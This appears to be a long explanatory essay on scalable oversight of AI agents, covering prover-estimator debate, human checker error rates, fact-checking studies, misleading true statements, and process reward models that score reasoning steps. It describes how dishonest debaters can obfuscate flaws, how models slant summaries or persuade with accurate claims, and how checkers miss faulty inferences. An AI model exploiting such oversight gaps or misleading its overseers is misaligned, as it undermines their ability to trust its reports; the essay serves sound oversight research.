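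Suppose such an argument has 1,000 plausible steps and one of them is flawed. An honest opponent that can only guess will name the flawed step in one debate out of 1,000. In the other 999, the verifier checks a sound step and sides with the dishonest debater. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) notes that obfuscation also arose without prompting in earlier experiments, which Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

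The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by requiring a complete transcript in which a person could judge every step. This demands a lot of the proposer, who for a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

Debates that focus on one sub-claim at a time need much less writing. In an example from the 2026 paper, one system writes a change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns a wrong value. The coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes what one library call does. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version. The dispute began with an inference about complex code, but the judge now only has to check an observational claim about which version is installed,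 which takes seconds. An obfuscated argument prevents this narrowing, because the opponent doesn't know which sub-claim to challenge.

In *prover-estimator debate*, the prover splits its claim into sub-claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each a probability and no longer has to find the flaw. The prover then picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim until it reaches a question that a human can judge. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that neither side can find it, the estimator can give many sub-claims low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably show that any particular probability is wrong.

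The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a false argument, using an amount of computation comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can win only if it has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its sub-claims change slightly.

An argument that needs all of 100 sub-claims to be true is unstable. If the estimator gives each a 99 percent probability and they are independent, the probability that all are true is only 37 percent. To win, the prover would have to dispute a difference of one percentage point. Such small doubts would barely affect an argument that needs only 60 of the 100 to be true. Stability is similar to the robustness that makes spot checks work, but it applies to the steps of an argument instead of the oracle's answers.

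The protocol rejects a true conclusion if every efficient argument for it is unstable, because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones. The guarantee for honest provers also requires the prover to estimate probabilities accurately enough to know which sub-claim to dispute. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has listed this requirement among the method's open problems.

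Winning on average also allows some false arguments to succeed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore requires a developer to show that the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, and separately that it can't cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate.

The proof itself was hard to check. An earlier preprint on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, while the corrected version uses the probability of each sub-claim on its own. Three other researchers, who are now co-authors, found and fixed the mistake. The original authors had missed it, even though they are experts in this kind of mathematics and had every reason to get it right.

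### Checkers who make mistakes

The simplest of these protocols treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition, but people and instruments can be systematically wrong. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) considers a human oracle that is wrong on a small fraction of questions, but nobody knows which. He proposes letting the opponent change that fraction of the oracle's answers in any way. If both debaters play perfectly, the proposer can then win only with an argument that survives errors in any set of answers of that size.

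It is hard to decide which questions an error rate should be measured on. People might be wrong on 1 percent of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer towards unusual questions on which people are wrong much more often. Instruments can have the same problem. A wind gauge that jams for one day a year is very reliable on average but useless to someone who needs readings only from that day.

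In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the error rate for questions with no known answers. Irving replied that larger and more expert teams could sometimes provide better answers. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise the assumed error rate until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little, an option he admitted "isn't amazing".

A person can also misread an accurate record. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a human who checks an LLM's claim one detail at a time. She rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed. Suppose that a check, done correctly, lets a false claim pass with probability at most *q*, and that she does it correctly with probability at least *c*. A false claim then passes that check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 −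 *q*). Each further check multiplies the bound by another such factor, so the more checks she requires, the less likely she is to accept a false claim.

But a true claim has to pass every check too. In each round, the model might give an inadequate answer or the person might make a mistake, and either can lead to the claim being rejected. Adding more checks therefore rejects more true claims as well as more false ones.

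In one of their numerical examples, a correct check lets a false claim pass at most 20 percent of the time. The person checks correctly 98.5 percent of the time at first, and this falls by 0.1 percentage points each round as she tires. The aim is to accept at most 10 percent of false claims and reject at most 20 percent of true ones. A single check isn't enough, because a false claim could pass it 21 percent of the time. Two checks bring this below 5 percent. Reviews of two to eleven checks meet both targets, but with twelve or more, a true claim no longer has a guaranteed 80 percent chance of acceptance.

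The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 observations. Suppose the overseer does each check correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and every mistake makes a true report look false. If she rejects the conclusion at the first failed check, a true conclusion survives 950 checks only 39 percent of the time, 300 checks 74 percent of the time, and a single check 99.9 percent of the time. A fragile conclusion therefore takes many checks and is also likely to be rejected when it's true.

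Splitting up a hard inference can still help if the pieces are easy enough. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) with the same total effort. She can multiply them herself, which is an exact test but easy to get wrong, or do five easier randomised tests, each of which misses a wrong product at most half the time. In their example, the direct method could accept a false product up to 6.2 percent of the time, above the 5 percent target. The five tests would do so up to 3.3 percent of the time, and would still pass a true product at least 91 percent of the time. But these figures depend on assumptions about how demanding each task is, not on measurements of people. If direct multiplication were half as demanding as they assumed, it would meet their targets too.

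An overseer can repeat a failed check before rejecting a claim. This keeps many true claims from being rejected, but it also gives false ones a second chance to pass. Repeating a log search takes seconds, and a slip is unlikely to happen twice. Rereading a long proof takes about as much work as the first reading, and the same reader may well repeat a mistake.

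## What does fact-checking show about checking facts and checking conclusions?

The error rates in these calculations are assumptions. Fact-checking research can supply some measured rates, because researchers have compared the verdicts of human and automated fact-checkers on thousands of claims. Most of those claims were recalled ones about public matters, which a checker compares with an encyclopedia, a news report or a scientific paper. Much of the work in fact-checking is finding the right source, whereas the engineer checking an agent's report on a private log already knows which file to open. The research is therefore only a partial guide to checking such reports.

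### Splitting a text into single claims

An automated fact-checker for long texts typically splits the text into short statements that each contain one piece of information. For each statement, it retrieves passages from a source such as Wikipedia. It then asks a language model whether the passages *entail* the statement, meaning that the statement must be true if the passages are.

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used this method to grade biographies that three AI systems wrote of 183 people. They split the text because 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. In the version with human checkers, one group of annotators corrected a machine-made list of the facts in each biography, and another group looked up each fact. The FActScore is the percentage of facts that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58 percent, and PerplexityAI, which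 could search the web, scored about 71 percent.

The biographies contained 26 to 41 facts on average, and checking each biography cost about $4. When two people checked the same biographies, they agreed 88 to 96 percent of the time, depending on which system had written them.

Min and colleagues then automated the checking. For each of the three systems, at least one version of their checker came within two percentage points of the human score, but no version did so for all three. The version that was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT was off by almost 10 for PerplexityAI.

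A checker's overall score can be accurate even when some of its verdicts are wrong. If it passes ten false statements and rejects ten true ones, the errors cancel out and the score is exactly right. This hardly matters to someone ranking models, but it matters to an overseer who has to accept or reject a particular report.

Min and colleagues also had ChatGPT check the facts in biographies written by InstructGPT, an older model, with and without passages from Wikipedia. Human annotators had found 42.5 percent of the facts supported. ChatGPT judged 82 percent supported without the passages and 48 percent with them. This comparison is directly relevant to judges who read only an agent's sentences, since they also check claims without the source. A current model remembers far more of Wikipedia than ChatGPT did in 2023, so it would probably do better without the passages, but that memory wouldn't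 help it check claims about a private log.

Retrieval can also fail. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's statements that annotators had marked as unsupported. Thirteen contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. For seven, the page as a whole didn't support the statement, often because it left out something it should have included if the statement were true. Annotators had marked three by mistake. One of these was the statement that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul*. Wikipedia mentions this on its page about *Românul* but not on its page about Arbore.

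Later tools changed the source or the models but kept the method. Wei and colleagues' SAFE (2024), which is unrelated to the 2026 system of the same name, looks claims up with Google Search. *FactAlign* (2024), a method for training models to write more accurate long answers, used SAFE's procedure but searched Wikipedia instead to save money. Its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. This gap would be expected if claims are often judged unsupported because a search found no evidence for them.

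By 2026, researchers could run such checks on a large scale. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a model with live web access rate 95,707 claims from conversations between people and chatbots. Paying human checkers four dollars for every 30 or so claims would have cost more than $12,000.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the original tool, lists the three assumptions behind the score: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, the source doesn't contradict itself, and every fact is equally important. The third assumption doesn't suit reasoning well, because a small miscount of the timeouts would lower the agent's score as much as an error that undermines its diagnosis.

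Splitting also removes the connections between statements. Suppose the engineer runs the agent's report through such a checker. The records support the count and the timing, but no line entails "the deployment caused the timeouts", so a strict checker marks that claim as unsupported, as it would nearly any causal conclusion, good or bad. If the agent leaves out the conclusion but still recommends undoing the deployment, every factual statement passes, and the engineer may draw the faulty conclusion herself.

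### Verifiers that accept too easily

A checker could still judge conclusions if its language model were good at inference, but the usual tests give little information about whether it is. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied a benchmark that combines nine datasets of claims and documents. They had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each document supported its claim and write out its reasoning. They kept the 24,100 of 30,400 cases in which its verdict matched the official label, and sorted the reasoning into six types.

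Usually, the model only had to find a passage that stated or contradicted the claim. It seldom had to combine information from several sentences, although one of the nine datasets required this about half the time. Checking a claim step by step was rarer still, appearing in at most about 0.9 percent of cases in any dataset. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that high scores mainly reflect skill at retrieval and simple entailment.

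Their filter may exaggerate this somewhat. They dropped about a fifth of the cases because GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, and those could well be the cases that needed more reasoning. But they also found that a specialised seven-billion-parameter verifier and a smaller one they trained themselves did little better than chance on mathematical claims.

In one example, the larger verifier is given the statement that water boils at 212°F and rejects the claim that it boils at 100°C. The smaller verifier, which writes out its reasoning first, correctly accepts the claim, even though its reasoning includes the false statement that 100°C is the same as 100°F.

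Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested inference more directly in *When Verification Fails*. They suspected that models check the most prominent part of a claim and accept the whole claim if that part holds. Suppose that in a trial, 40 of 100 patients improved on a drug and 30 of 100 on a placebo, while 20 patients on the drug and 5 on the placebo had headaches. Someone then claims that "the drug, which helped 40 patients, caused fewer headaches than the placebo." A checker can confirm the 40 patients from a single sentence, but it has to compare the two headache figures to find the error.

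To build such claims, Liu and colleagues started with true claims about clinical trial reports, tables and charts. For each, they wrote five facts that a reader could take straight from the evidence, three statements that each combined at least two of those facts, and three conclusions that each combined at least two of those statements. They then corrupted one of the statements or conclusions, for example by overgeneralising it, and left all five facts intact. GPT-5-mini did the drafting, and people removed claims that were ambiguous or accidentally true, which left about 200 false claims for each kind of evidence. For comparison, they used false claims from existing benchmarks. These claims usually have one conspicuous error, such as a changed number.

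All eight commercial models they tested rejected fewer of the new false claims than of the ordinary ones, for all three kinds of evidence. The results for three of the models on trial reports and charts show how much the size of the drop varied:

| Evidence and model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | False combinations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial reports, GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
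| Trial reports, Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% |
| Trial reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| Charts, GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% |
| Charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 94.8% | 83.1% |

Newer models may have narrowed these gaps, but the finding about where the failure occurs will probably last longer. A model could accept a false combination because it missed a relevant fact or because it failed to put the facts together. To find out which, Liu and colleagues gave the models the five facts as a list, but this brought no consistent improvement. When they added the statements that connected the facts, the models rejected more of the false claims, and when they added the conclusions too, the models did almost perfectly on trial reports and tables. Adding the conclusions nearly supplies the answer, since the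 model only has to notice that the claim differs from them. Still, the failure of the bare list suggests that an overseer can't fix a checker's faulty inferences by confirming the observations for it.

Stricter instructions didn't fix the problem either. Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part of it. One version of the instructions also told it to list the parts first. The model rejected more false combinations, but also more true claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell on the same trade-off curve without special instructions, so its better record at catching false combinations seems to come from caution rather than better reasoning. Training a small model on such examples also mainly made it reject more claims of every kind.

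This is good evidence that a checker can be reliable on observations and much less reliable on the inferences that connect them, which supports measuring its error rates separately for each. It gives less support to adding a separate inference check, because a stricter check by the same model reduces one kind of error but increases another. The extra check has to include something the first one lacked, such as a better reasoner, an experiment or an opponent who can point to the faulty step.

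### Can human fact-checkers judge causes and predictions?

Political fact-checkers also have to judge claims that no document can settle. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) criticized fact-checkers for giving a single verdict to a statement that contains several facts, and for rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. They argued that both practices assume facts are unambiguous and therefore not open to genuine political debate.

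Splitting a statement into single claims deals with the complaint about statements that contain several facts, but it doesn't help with predictions. If a politician says that a tax cut will create 100,000 jobs, a checker can look up the forecast she relied on and ask how accurate such forecasts have been. This is a useful way to check how strong her support is, but "true" and "false" are the wrong labels for the result.

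Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had overgeneralised, drawing on some organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently, and had offered no numbers for some of their criticisms. Amazeen's study in the same paper found a high level of consistency in fact-checking.

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, Uscinski (2015) answered that fact-checkers could agree because they share the same political biases, so their agreement does not establish accuracy. He also accused Amazeen of ignoring the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes.

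Uscinski is right that checkers can agree and still be wrong, just as Churchland's caloric believers could all give the same false report. Agreement is still a minimum requirement, because if two checkers often disagree about the same claims, at least one of them is often wrong.

Studies of whether fact-checkers agree with each other have reached different results. Lim compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), only about one statement in ten was checked by both outlets, and their ratings of those statements showed little agreement. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) collected 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact and found 749 matching claims. After the researchers adjusted the ratings, only one pair of verdicts conflicted.

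The studies cover different pairs of outlets, but the way they compare ratings could also explain much of the gap. If one outlet calls a claim "false" and another calls it "mostly false", a strict comparison counts this as a disagreement and a lenient one doesn't. The difference may not matter to an overseer who only has to accept or reject a report, but it would affect a training process that turns the ratings into rewards.

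An overall agreement rate can't settle the dispute between Uscinski and Amazeen, because it combines plain facts with causal claims. Fact-checkers might agree almost perfectly on unemployment figures but hardly at all on what caused them. Similarly, a developer who reports that two judges agreed on 90 percent of an AI agent's statements should give separate figures for the agent's observations and conclusions.

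### True statements that mislead

Fact-checkers may not have flagged some of the most harmful claims about vaccines. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourcing and machine learning to estimate how 13,206 links about vaccines affected vaccination in the United States.

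Penn Engineering, part of Watts's university, describes the study in *Reexamining Misinformation*. That account contrasts a false post about microchips in the vaccine with a factual article about a healthy young person who died after getting vaccinated. Fact-checkers flag the post, but the article contains no false sentence to flag. A reader may still conclude from it that the vaccine is dangerous, which a single death can't establish. By the study's estimate, unflagged content that encouraged scepticism did 46 times as much damage overall as flagged misinformation.

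Most of that difference comes from how many people saw each kind of content. MIT Sloan (2024) reports that the unflagged content was less persuasive but reached far more people. An engineer reads the agent's report once, however misleading it is, so the factor of 46 doesn't apply to her. Unflagged content also isn't necessarily true, since fact-checkers examine only some of what people post. But a reader can draw a false conclusion from an agent's report, as from an article, even if every sentence in it would pass a check.

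Costello and colleagues tested something closer to an AI system's report. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for it. With the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers also told the model to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.55 points, and the share of false claims fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent.

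The demand for accuracy removed most of the effect. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15 percent of conversations in which the model refused or ended up arguing against the theory. The few remaining false claims probably don't explain the effect that was left, because belief still rose by about 5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion the claims support. Their claim-by-claim check measured only local truth.

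An AI system can also slant a summary without anyone telling it to mislead. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave models three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. They asked for a neutral summary, then for one on behalf of an institution with a stake in the outcome, such as one that wanted more customers. Across 160 scenarios and 12 model configurations, the institution's goal hardly changed which facts the models included. Even in the most affected configuration, the shift amounted to dropping one unfavourable fact in about every ten summaries. The models more often moved favourable facts to the front or softened the wording, as in "just $8,900" for a maximum cost of $8,900. A fact-by-fact check would pass both summaries. Giannouris and colleagues measured the text rather than its effect on readers, so the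 size of the harm is unclear.

Language models are also vulnerable as readers. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that 14 models often accepted rumours after reading true posts, none of which established the rumour on its own. They also found that a check for direct support improved the decisions of the models they tried it on.

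Misleading people with only true statements may be rare. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders tried to talk people into particular answers. They used misleading statements but no false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, or 1.4 percent. But those persuaders could use false statements, and often did. If an overseer reliably catches false observations but accepts conclusions without checking them, training could push a model towards the kind of argument that Costello and colleagues' chatbot used when it had to be accurate.

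Judges in the same persuasion study agreed less on which statements were misleading than on any other category, including false statements. The human judges' kappa for misleading statements was only 0.36. A reward for "not misleading" would therefore be much noisier than a reward for stating facts correctly.

The engineer has one advantage over someone who checks a news article, because the agent's records are finite. Nobody can list everything that an article about vaccines leaves out, but a second reader can search the agent's records for whatever would most damage its conclusion. If the records include the server's schedule, that reader could find the backup job that starts at 02:00 every night. Checking the schedule takes seconds, but to see why it matters, the reader has to infer that something else could have slowed the server down, and the agent's report, however accurate, contains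 no hint of that possibility.

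## Does step-by-step supervision of written reasoning catch both kinds of error?

Process supervision judges the reasoning behind an answer one step at a time, whereas fact-checkers usually judge a finished text. In principle, it could therefore flag a misread log at one step and a bad inference at another. Whether it does depends mainly on what the judge has access to and the source of its training labels.

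### How a process reward model learns to score steps

A PRM learns from chains of reasoning in which every step is labeled right or wrong. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Med-PRM*, a paper on medical reasoning. Developers put a special marker after each step, and the model predicts a plus or a minus there. The probability it gives to the plus is the step's score. Training moves these scores closer to the labels.

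Developers can then use the PRM to choose between answers. They have another model write, say, 64 solutions to a problem, and give each solution the score of its worst step, so a solution whose steps score 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.2. They either pick the solution with the highest score, or add up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer and pick the answer with the highest total. They can also use the scores to train the model that writes the solutions.

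The early work was on mathematics. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer alone. Feedback on final answers was enough to keep wrong answers low, and it needed fewer labels. Feedback on the steps, or something that approximated it, helped keep errors in the reasoning low. Lightman and colleagues (2023) then paid people to check every step of a large set of solutions. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this improved performance by about 8 percent over training on final answers.

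Human labels are expensive, so many later PRMs learn from sampled continuations instead. A program cuts a solution off after a given step and has a model finish it several times. It then labels the step correct if any attempt reaches the right answer, or scores the step by the share of attempts that do.

Such a label records whether a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is true. Suppose the log shows 1,200 timeouts for one hour, but the agent reports 4,120. Under the company's rule, the release must be withdrawn if there are more than 1,000. The continuations will still reach the right verdict, so the false count will get a good label. Yun and colleagues point out the opposite problem, that a true and sensible step on a hard question can get a bad label because every attempt that follows it fails.

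Labels can also come from a proof checker. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label the steps of proofs, then trains a verifier that reads only ordinary language. Lean very reliably checks whether a formal step follows, but it can't check how many timeouts are in a log.

### What mathematics leaves out

A typical maths problem states its own premises, so nearly all the labels on a solution's steps are judgements about inference. The solver can still misread the problem. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for process reward models (PRMs), gives an example in which the problem places John in New York and a step places him in London. A PRM can catch this because the problem is part of its input. *LSR-Ben* has a separate category for false knowledge from outside the problem. A PRM can catch that kind of error only if it learned the correct fact in training or has a source to check.

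The success of PRMs in maths is therefore mostly evidence about inferences. It also transfers poorly. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested maths-trained PRMs on faulty medical reasoning. The best of those that first reproduced their published maths scores caught 31.7 percent of the faulty steps, and two others caught about 5 percent. These PRMs may have too little medical knowledge, so the result doesn't show that factual errors in particular caused the low scores.

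Judging each step "given the previous steps" can also let through a conclusion that rests on a misreported observation. If the agent reports 4,120 timeouts when the log has 412 and concludes that the release must come down, the conclusion follows from the reported count, so a judge who follows the instruction literally will pass it.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats the correctness of individual steps after an error as undefined. It labels the whole chain up to each point instead, which in effect trains the PRM to find the first error. This is enough to reject a chain if the judge flags the false count. But a judge who can't see the log may well pass the count, and then nothing later in the chain looks wrong.

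Someone who wants to repair the reasoning also needs to know which later steps depend on the false one. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call a step that is valid but rests on a false premise an "accumulation error". In their method, a language model first lists the earlier steps that each step depends on. The model then checks each step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against those premises only. Finally, a program traces these dependencies and marks every valid step that rests on a faulty one.

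They tested the method on incorrect solutions to grade-school maths problems. When GPT-4o classified each step given the whole solution so far, it recognised 13.2 percent of the accumulation errors. With the premise links, this rose to 44.9 percent, while its accuracy on correct steps fell only from 95.8 to 94.2 percent. The model o1-preview supplied the reference labels, and the researchers disagreed with 5 of the 71 error labels they checked by hand.

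The links helped less with the original errors, on which GPT-4o improved from 48.2 to 55.1 percent. The program can only pass on an error that the model has already found, so it would still miss a misreading of the log that the model hadn't noticed. But an overseer can also use a list of premises to decide what to check. If nine later steps depend on the count of timeouts and none depends on the name of the server, she should start with the count.

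### A test that scored facts and logic separately

Jacovi and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the two kinds of error in the same reasoning. Their annotators judged facts and logic in separate tasks. Their dataset, REVEAL, has 1,002 chains of reasoning that three language models wrote in answer to 704 questions. Some questions test general knowledge, and others require estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. The models answered from memory, so the factual steps are recalled claims rather than observational ones. But the verifiers compared each claim with a Wikipedia paragraph, much as an overseer compares an observational claim with a record.

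Facts looked like the weaker part of the reasoning. In 77.3 percent of the chains, the retrieved paragraphs did not fully support at least one factual step, while 18.5 percent of the chains had a logically wrong step. Only 200 chains had neither problem. By subtraction, only about 27 of the 802 faulty chains had a logical error but no unsupported factual step, so a perfect check of factual support would have caught nearly all the faulty chains.

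But an unsupported step can still be true. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 steps that the retrieved paragraphs neither supported nor contradicted, and found that 19 were false and 21 were true. In 13 of the true cases, the paragraph was relevant, but connecting it to the claim required further knowledge, such as that "ACM" stands for the Association for Computing Machinery. In six others, the search had returned an irrelevant paragraph. The problem was worse for estimation questions, because Wikipedia rarely gives figures for things like a school's water use.

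Unsupported steps made up 38.6 percent of the factual steps. If the sample of 40 is representative, about 18 percent of all factual steps were both unsupported and false. Partly supported and contradicted steps would add some more. Of the logical steps, 12.5 percent were wrong. So the models probably did make more factual errors than logical ones, but by a much smaller margin than 77.3 to 18.5.

Jacovi and colleagues then tested five verifiers on both tasks. These were four general language models given a few examples, and a smaller T5 model specialised in detecting whether one text entails another. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100, balances missed errors against false alarms, and gives each class equal weight. To judge a whole chain, a verifier either gave a single verdict or judged each step according to its type, in which case the chain failed if any step failed.

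| Verifier | Factual support | Logic | Whole chain, single verdict | Whole chain, combined step verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 65.2 | 59.4 | 41.5 | 54.4 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 | 35.6 | 71.9 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 85.9 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 76.4 |
| T5 entailment model | 88.4 | 47.3 | not tested | not tested |

Every verifier did better on factual support than on logic, which is where the reasoning itself seemed strongest. Noisier labels probably don't explain the gap, because annotators agreed about equally on both tasks, scoring 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both figures are low, and Jacovi and colleagues excluded the 18 percent of chains with the most disputed steps before testing the verifiers. The verifiers' scores therefore leave out many of the borderline cases an overseer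 would face in practice.

The factual task was also easier than real fact-checking, because the verifiers didn't have to find the evidence. The task became harder when they had to distinguish claims the paragraph contradicted from claims it didn't settle, and the best score fell to 70.7, although three-class and two-class scores aren't directly comparable.

The T5 model's scores are the strongest evidence in the table for using different checkers. It was the best at factual support and the worst at logic, where it scored barely above the 44 that a verifier would get by calling every step correct. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, concludes from REVEAL's results that skill at one task correlates only weakly with skill at the other, and that using one model for both may therefore give worse results. But the weak correlation in this table is due to the T5 model. Among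 the four general models, any model that beat another on factual support did at least as well as that model on logic. A small specialised checker may need a second checker alongside it, but the results don't show that a strong general model does.

All four general models scored higher when their verdicts on single steps were combined than when they gave one verdict on the whole chain. With one overall verdict, three of them scored below the roughly 44 they would have got by rejecting every chain. But the combined method both judged steps one at a time and asked a different question about each type of step. Jacovi and colleagues didn't test asking the same question about every step, so we can't tell from REVEAL how much of the gain came from sorting the steps by type. The combined method also rejects a chain if any step is bad, which suits a dataset where 80 percent of the chains are faulty.

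No model scored above 65 at naming a step's type, which counts against schemes that sort claims, but the metric overstates the problem. Only about 1 percent of the steps combined new facts with inference, yet macro-F1 gives those steps a third of the weight. A model that missed all of them and sorted every other step perfectly would score about 66. PaLM 2 scored 64.1, so it may have sorted ordinary steps very well. The other models scored 52 or less, so they must have made many mistakes on ordinary steps.

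### Newer reasoning and newer checkers

All the models in REVEAL are long out of date. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) collected reasoning from ten later models that were given the relevant documents. Human annotators labelled 2,044 steps. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, 44 to 49 percent of the steps were unfaithful to the passages, compared with 29 to 31 percent on logic questions from exams.

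A model can therefore get facts wrong even when it has the source. The errors include attaching details to the wrong person and claiming that information is missing when the passage contains it. The percentages are far higher than in ordinary use, though, because Pham and colleagues chose chains that three AI judges had disagreed about. They also took the two kinds of error from different questions, so the gap may reflect the questions as much as the models.

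They found that 49.5 percent of the chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. The share was similar for the fact-based questions (51.6 percent) and the logic questions (47.3 percent). A developer who rewards only final answers would therefore reward about half of these faulty chains, whichever kind of error they contain.

Zheng and colleagues measured how well a newer PRM catches particular errors. They had language models insert 14 types of error into sound medical reasoning, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. In one example, the reasoning cites a blood test result that appears nowhere in the patient's case, relies on it in later steps, and still reaches the right diagnosis. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter PRM on a separate part of the data. It caught these shares of the faulty steps:

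| Inserted error | Faulty steps caught |
|---|---|
| Altered number | 97.5% |
| Circular argument | 91.5% |
| Invented finding or other detail | 86.4% |
| Overconfident claim | 86.3% |
| Reversed order of causes or events | 73.6% |
| Contradiction between steps | 71.3% |
| Replaced medical fact | 67.2% |
| Missing prerequisite | 53.4% |

Factual and inferential errors both appear near the top and near the bottom of this list, and the information the PRM had seems to matter more than which kind of error it was checking. It received the patient's case but no medical reference, so it could check an invented test result against the text but had to rely on its training to recognise a replaced medical fact. The difference between 86.4 and 67.2 percent is what one would expect if observational claims are easier to check than recalled ones when the checker has the record but no other source. It isn't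 a controlled comparison, since the two types of error also differ in other ways.

The PRM did worst when a necessary step was missing, perhaps because the chain then contains no false sentence to flag. The agent that never considers the backup job also leaves out a necessary step.

These rates may be too optimistic. Mukherjee and colleagues found that models detected errors inserted on purpose more easily than errors that models had made themselves, and all the errors in *MedPRMBench* are inserted.

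Zheng and colleagues also prompted 20 other models, some specialised in medicine, to check the steps. GPT-5.4, the best of them, flagged 79.0 percent of the faulty steps in the altered chains but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Its scores for some factual and inferential errors are nearly identical, at 75.2 for invented details and 75.9 for both replaced facts and reversed order. But each score covers every step in the chains that contain that error, including steps with other errors or none, so it could hide real differences between the types. A stronger test of a current model would measure missed errors and false alarms separately for factual and logical steps in the same chains.

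### Checking premises and logic by different means

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) built *VeriCoT*, a checker that tests inferences and premises separately. A language model translates each step into a logical formula, and a solver (a program that can prove whether one formula follows from others) tests whether the step follows from what came before. If it doesn't, the language model looks for a premise that would make it follow, either in the source text or in common sense. A model acting as judge can then check whether the source supports the premise or, if the premise comes from common sense, whether it is acceptable.

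In their example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step in the reasoning is that he is at most 18 that year. This doesn't follow from his birth year without a premise about how ages work, so the checker adds one and labels it common sense. The rule that a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies comes from the source document. With these premises, the solver can prove that Charlie qualifies.

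In the server example, this method would expose the weak point in the agent's diagnosis. "The deployment caused the timeouts" doesn't follow from the count and the timing, so to prove it the checker would need a premise such as "timeouts that begin just after a deployment are caused by it". The engineer can see at once that this is false as a general rule, even if she hadn't noticed the gap in the original report.

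Feng and colleagues' strict checker, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed only 45.2 percent of chains on logic puzzles, 25.3 percent on biomedical questions and 15.2 percent on tax law. In tax law, 87 percent of the chains that passed had the right answer, compared with 80 percent of all chains, but only about one in six right answers came with a chain that passed. Chains failed most often because the checker couldn't find premises to support a step, which fits REVEAL's finding that steps lack support more often than they fail logically.

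Part of the low pass rate is due to the method, because good reasoning about causes or probabilities often can't be written as a proof. The solver's guarantee also covers only the formulas, so if the language model translates a step wrongly, a valid proof may have nothing to do with what the agent wrote.

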